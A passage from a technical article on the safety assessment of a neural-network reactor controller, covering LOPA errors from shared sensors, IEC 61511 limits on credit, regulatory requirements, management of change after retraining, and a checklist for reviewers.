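The most serious mistake in a LOPA is counting the same equipment twice. Suppose the reactor's temperature transmitter sticks or reads low 0.02 times a year, and these faults make up a fifth of the dangerous errors. If the trip uses the same transmitter, it will also miss the rising temperature. The table compares this case with the others, against a target of 0.0001 accidents per year.

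| Assumption | Calculation | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator has time to respond | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Operator has no time | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 |
| No time, but a better trip | 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Better trip shares the network's transmitter | 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Separate transmitters, but 5% of their faults affect both | 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.099 × 0.001 | 0.0011 |
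| Weaker trip, with the fallback counted as independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weaker trip, when half the errors also disable the fallback | 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 | 0.00055 |

Sharing the transmitter makes the accident rate 200 times the target, and a more reliable trip valve would hardly change it. With separate transmitters, deposits could still coat both probes, and even if only 5 percent of faults affect both, the rate is about 11 times the target. A different type of sensor, or one in a different place, would reduce these shared faults. IEC allows a plant to share a device between control and trip in such a case only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

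The example fallback reads the same transmitter as the network and controls the same coolant supply. If half of the network's dangerous errors come from those shared parts, the fallback fails in 55 percent of cases, and the accident rate with the weaker trip is more than five times the target. A company might want to count the fallback because, as the last two rows show, the weaker trip would be enough if the fallback were independent and failed one time in ten.

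The 2016 edition of the standard limits such credit. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains that a safeguard inside the ordinary control system can reduce the calculated risk by at most a factor of ten. If a failure of that system started the scenario, the plant may count only one such safeguard, so the system's clamps, filters, watchdogs and fallbacks can together reduce the calculated risk by at most a factor of ten. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the safeguard may share the control system's processor but needs its own sensor, input and output cards, and valve.

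If a network runs on a separate computer but its output still passes through the control system to the same valve, a plant has a weak case for treating the network as outside that system. Treating it as outside would allow the plant to credit two safeguards within the control system.

The standard also says that a hot backup controller, which takes over when the main one fails, is not independent of it. Marszal points out that the backup never takes over if the failure goes undetected. Likewise, the fallback never takes over if no watchdog or detector detects the network's error.

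### What the law and the standards require

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants that hold certain hazardous chemicals above set quantities to have a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures (29 CFR 1910.119). The procedure must cover the technical basis of each change, its effect on safety and who authorises it. "Replacements in kind", which meet the existing design specification, are exempt.

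Plants should treat a retrained network as a change, because it may respond differently in every state even if it has the same inputs and output limits as the old one. They will probably need a specific rule for this, since Marszal observes that changes to ordinary control loops often bypass the formal procedure.

In the United Kingdom, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations are binding on sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. IEC 61511 is not law, but HSE treats it as relevant good practice when judging whether a site complies. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* tells inspectors to expect a justification if a site uses a standard that is not currently recognised.

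The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to listed uses, including safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity, and the second to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as pressure equipment. A chemical reactor's controller may be in neither group. But the Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people, so having a separate trip doesn't automatically put the network outside the Act.

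The technical documents on AI mainly concern its use inside safety functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, does not recommend AI for software at SIL 2 or above. One reason is that AI makes the software's behavior harder to predict, understand and test. This is a strong argument against putting a network in the example reactor's trip, but it does not rule out using one in ordinary control.

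ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, as in the example reactor. This technical report describes methods but does not set requirements. It sorts AI systems by usage level, from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it.

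*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives an example of level D. A model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and informs the operators, while an independent shutdown system runs on conventional logic. A network in direct control is harder to place at level D because, even with separate wiring, it can affect the trip by creating too many demands on it.

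The planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems* says it is needed because existing functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively. Plants will use it together with those standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on 11 April 2026.

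The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary. Its most useful advice for a plant controller is to set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional control, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of operators and other machines.

### Which changes reopen the study

Retraining is the clearest reason to repeat the study, but the study can become invalid even when the network stays the same. If a new batch of catalyst is 10 percent more active, the reaction in the example reactor's normal state adds another 10.5 K per minute, and coolant at 300 K is then 5 K too warm. In the linear model, this change alone makes the network that cools by 2 K for each kelvin of *z* lose control of the reactor.

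IEC recommends reviewing changes to the control system, process or operating conditions for their effect on the frequency and nature of demands on the trip. The table applies this recommendation to the parts of the study.

| Change | Worksheet rows | Bounds and tests | LOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network with the same inputs and limits | Causes, but not the consequences of a given output | All that involve the network | New estimate of the error rate |
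| New, moved or recalibrated sensor | Rows caused by false readings; new rows for any added input | All that allow for sensor error | Check for parts shared with the trip |
| New catalyst or feed | All consequences and times | All that use the plant model, including the tolerance curve and safety filter | Trip setting and speed |
| Wider output limits | "More", "less" and "too fast" | Tolerance curve, reachable states and recovery runs | Time left for each safeguard |
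| Changed trip, alarm or fallback | Safeguards and actions | Recovery runs and the envelope's margin | Every scenario that counts it |

Part of the worksheet still holds after retraining, because coolant at 310 K heats the reactor at the same rate no matter which network set that temperature. Adding an input requires a new network, so the first row of the table also applies.

The work is easier if the team records what each result depends on when it first produces it. The relevant items are the network version, instruments, output limits, plant model, disturbances and safeguards. For each proposed change, the team can then proceed as follows:

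1. Mark every worksheet row, bound and test that depends on the changed item.
2. If the plant or the output limits have changed, recalculate the tolerance curve first, because it sets the limits for the other tests.
3. Repeat the marked bounds and searches, and rerun every case in which an earlier version failed or nearly failed.
4. Draw new random runs for any estimate of the failure rate.
5. Review the marked rows, add any new deviations and recalculate the LOPA.
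6. Keep the old network available, and have a named person authorise the new one before it controls the plant.

Comparing the old and new networks on recorded data does not justify skipping these steps, because the networks may agree in every recorded state and differ in states the plant has rarely reached. A verifier can bound the difference between their outputs over the whole operating envelope. If the difference never exceeds 0.5 K, it adds at most about 0.1 K to the example reactor's *z* in one sampling interval. The earlier proof still holds if at least that much of its 0.5 K allowance for disturbances was unused.

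A network that keeps learning while it runs has no fixed version to study. For direct control, it seems better to collect data continuously but release retrained networks only as numbered versions. Otherwise the safety analysis can rely only on parts that do not learn, such as fixed output limits and the trip.

### Signs that an assumption no longer holds

IEC requires plants to monitor the causes of demands on the trip. If the network causes 0.1 demands a year, as assumed, two in the same year would happen by chance in about one year in 200. A plant that sees two in a year should therefore return to conventional control and investigate. It should also investigate a single demand, but one demand alone doesn't show that the assumed rate is wrong.

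Trip demands should be rare, so engineers also need earlier warning signs. If the fallback fails one time in ten, more than about one emergency switch a year from the network to the fallback will put more than 0.1 demands a year on the trip. Three emergency switches in a few months are therefore a warning, even if the fallback handled all of them.

Some signs suggest what has changed. If the reactor runs slightly hotter than usual while its coolant is colder and the feed is the same, the jacket may be fouled or the catalyst more active. A growing difference between two transmitters' readings suggests a sensor fault. More alarms from the unfamiliar-input detector may mean the plant has moved into states the training data did not cover. Operators who keep switching the network off may have noticed a problem that no alarm detects, so the plant should record their reasons.

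### What a reviewer should ask to see

HSE's guidance for COMAH reports expects a list of the site's safety functions, evidence of how the site allocated them to protection layers, and a worked example of its modification procedure. For a plant with a neural network controller, a reviewer should also ask for:

- The controller specification, with the exact version of the network now running and proof that it is the version the team analysed.
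- The list of hazardous states, including any that the plant cannot measure directly.
- HAZOP rows that give a plant state and a size for each deviation, matched to the unsafe control actions.
- The tolerance curve for the worst permitted condition of the plant, such as the dirtiest jacket.
- The condition that any verifier checked, the assumptions behind it and the regions it left unresolved.
- The number of random runs, the distribution they came from, and every failed attempt before the successful one.
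- A drawing of the sensors, cards, processors and valves that the network, fallback and trip use, with shared parts marked.
- The LOPA, with evidence for the network's assumed error rate and the time each safeguard needs.
- A test in which the fallback and the trip acted on a deliberately bad output, from the most difficult state the plant could safely try.
- Records of trip demands, fallback switches, filter corrections and manual stops since the last change.
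- The supplier's agreement to report faults it finds in the same controller elsewhere.

If time is short, the drawing of shared parts is probably the best place to start. In the example reactor, one shared transmitter raises the accident rate 200-fold, and a reviewer can find it without knowing anything about neural networks.
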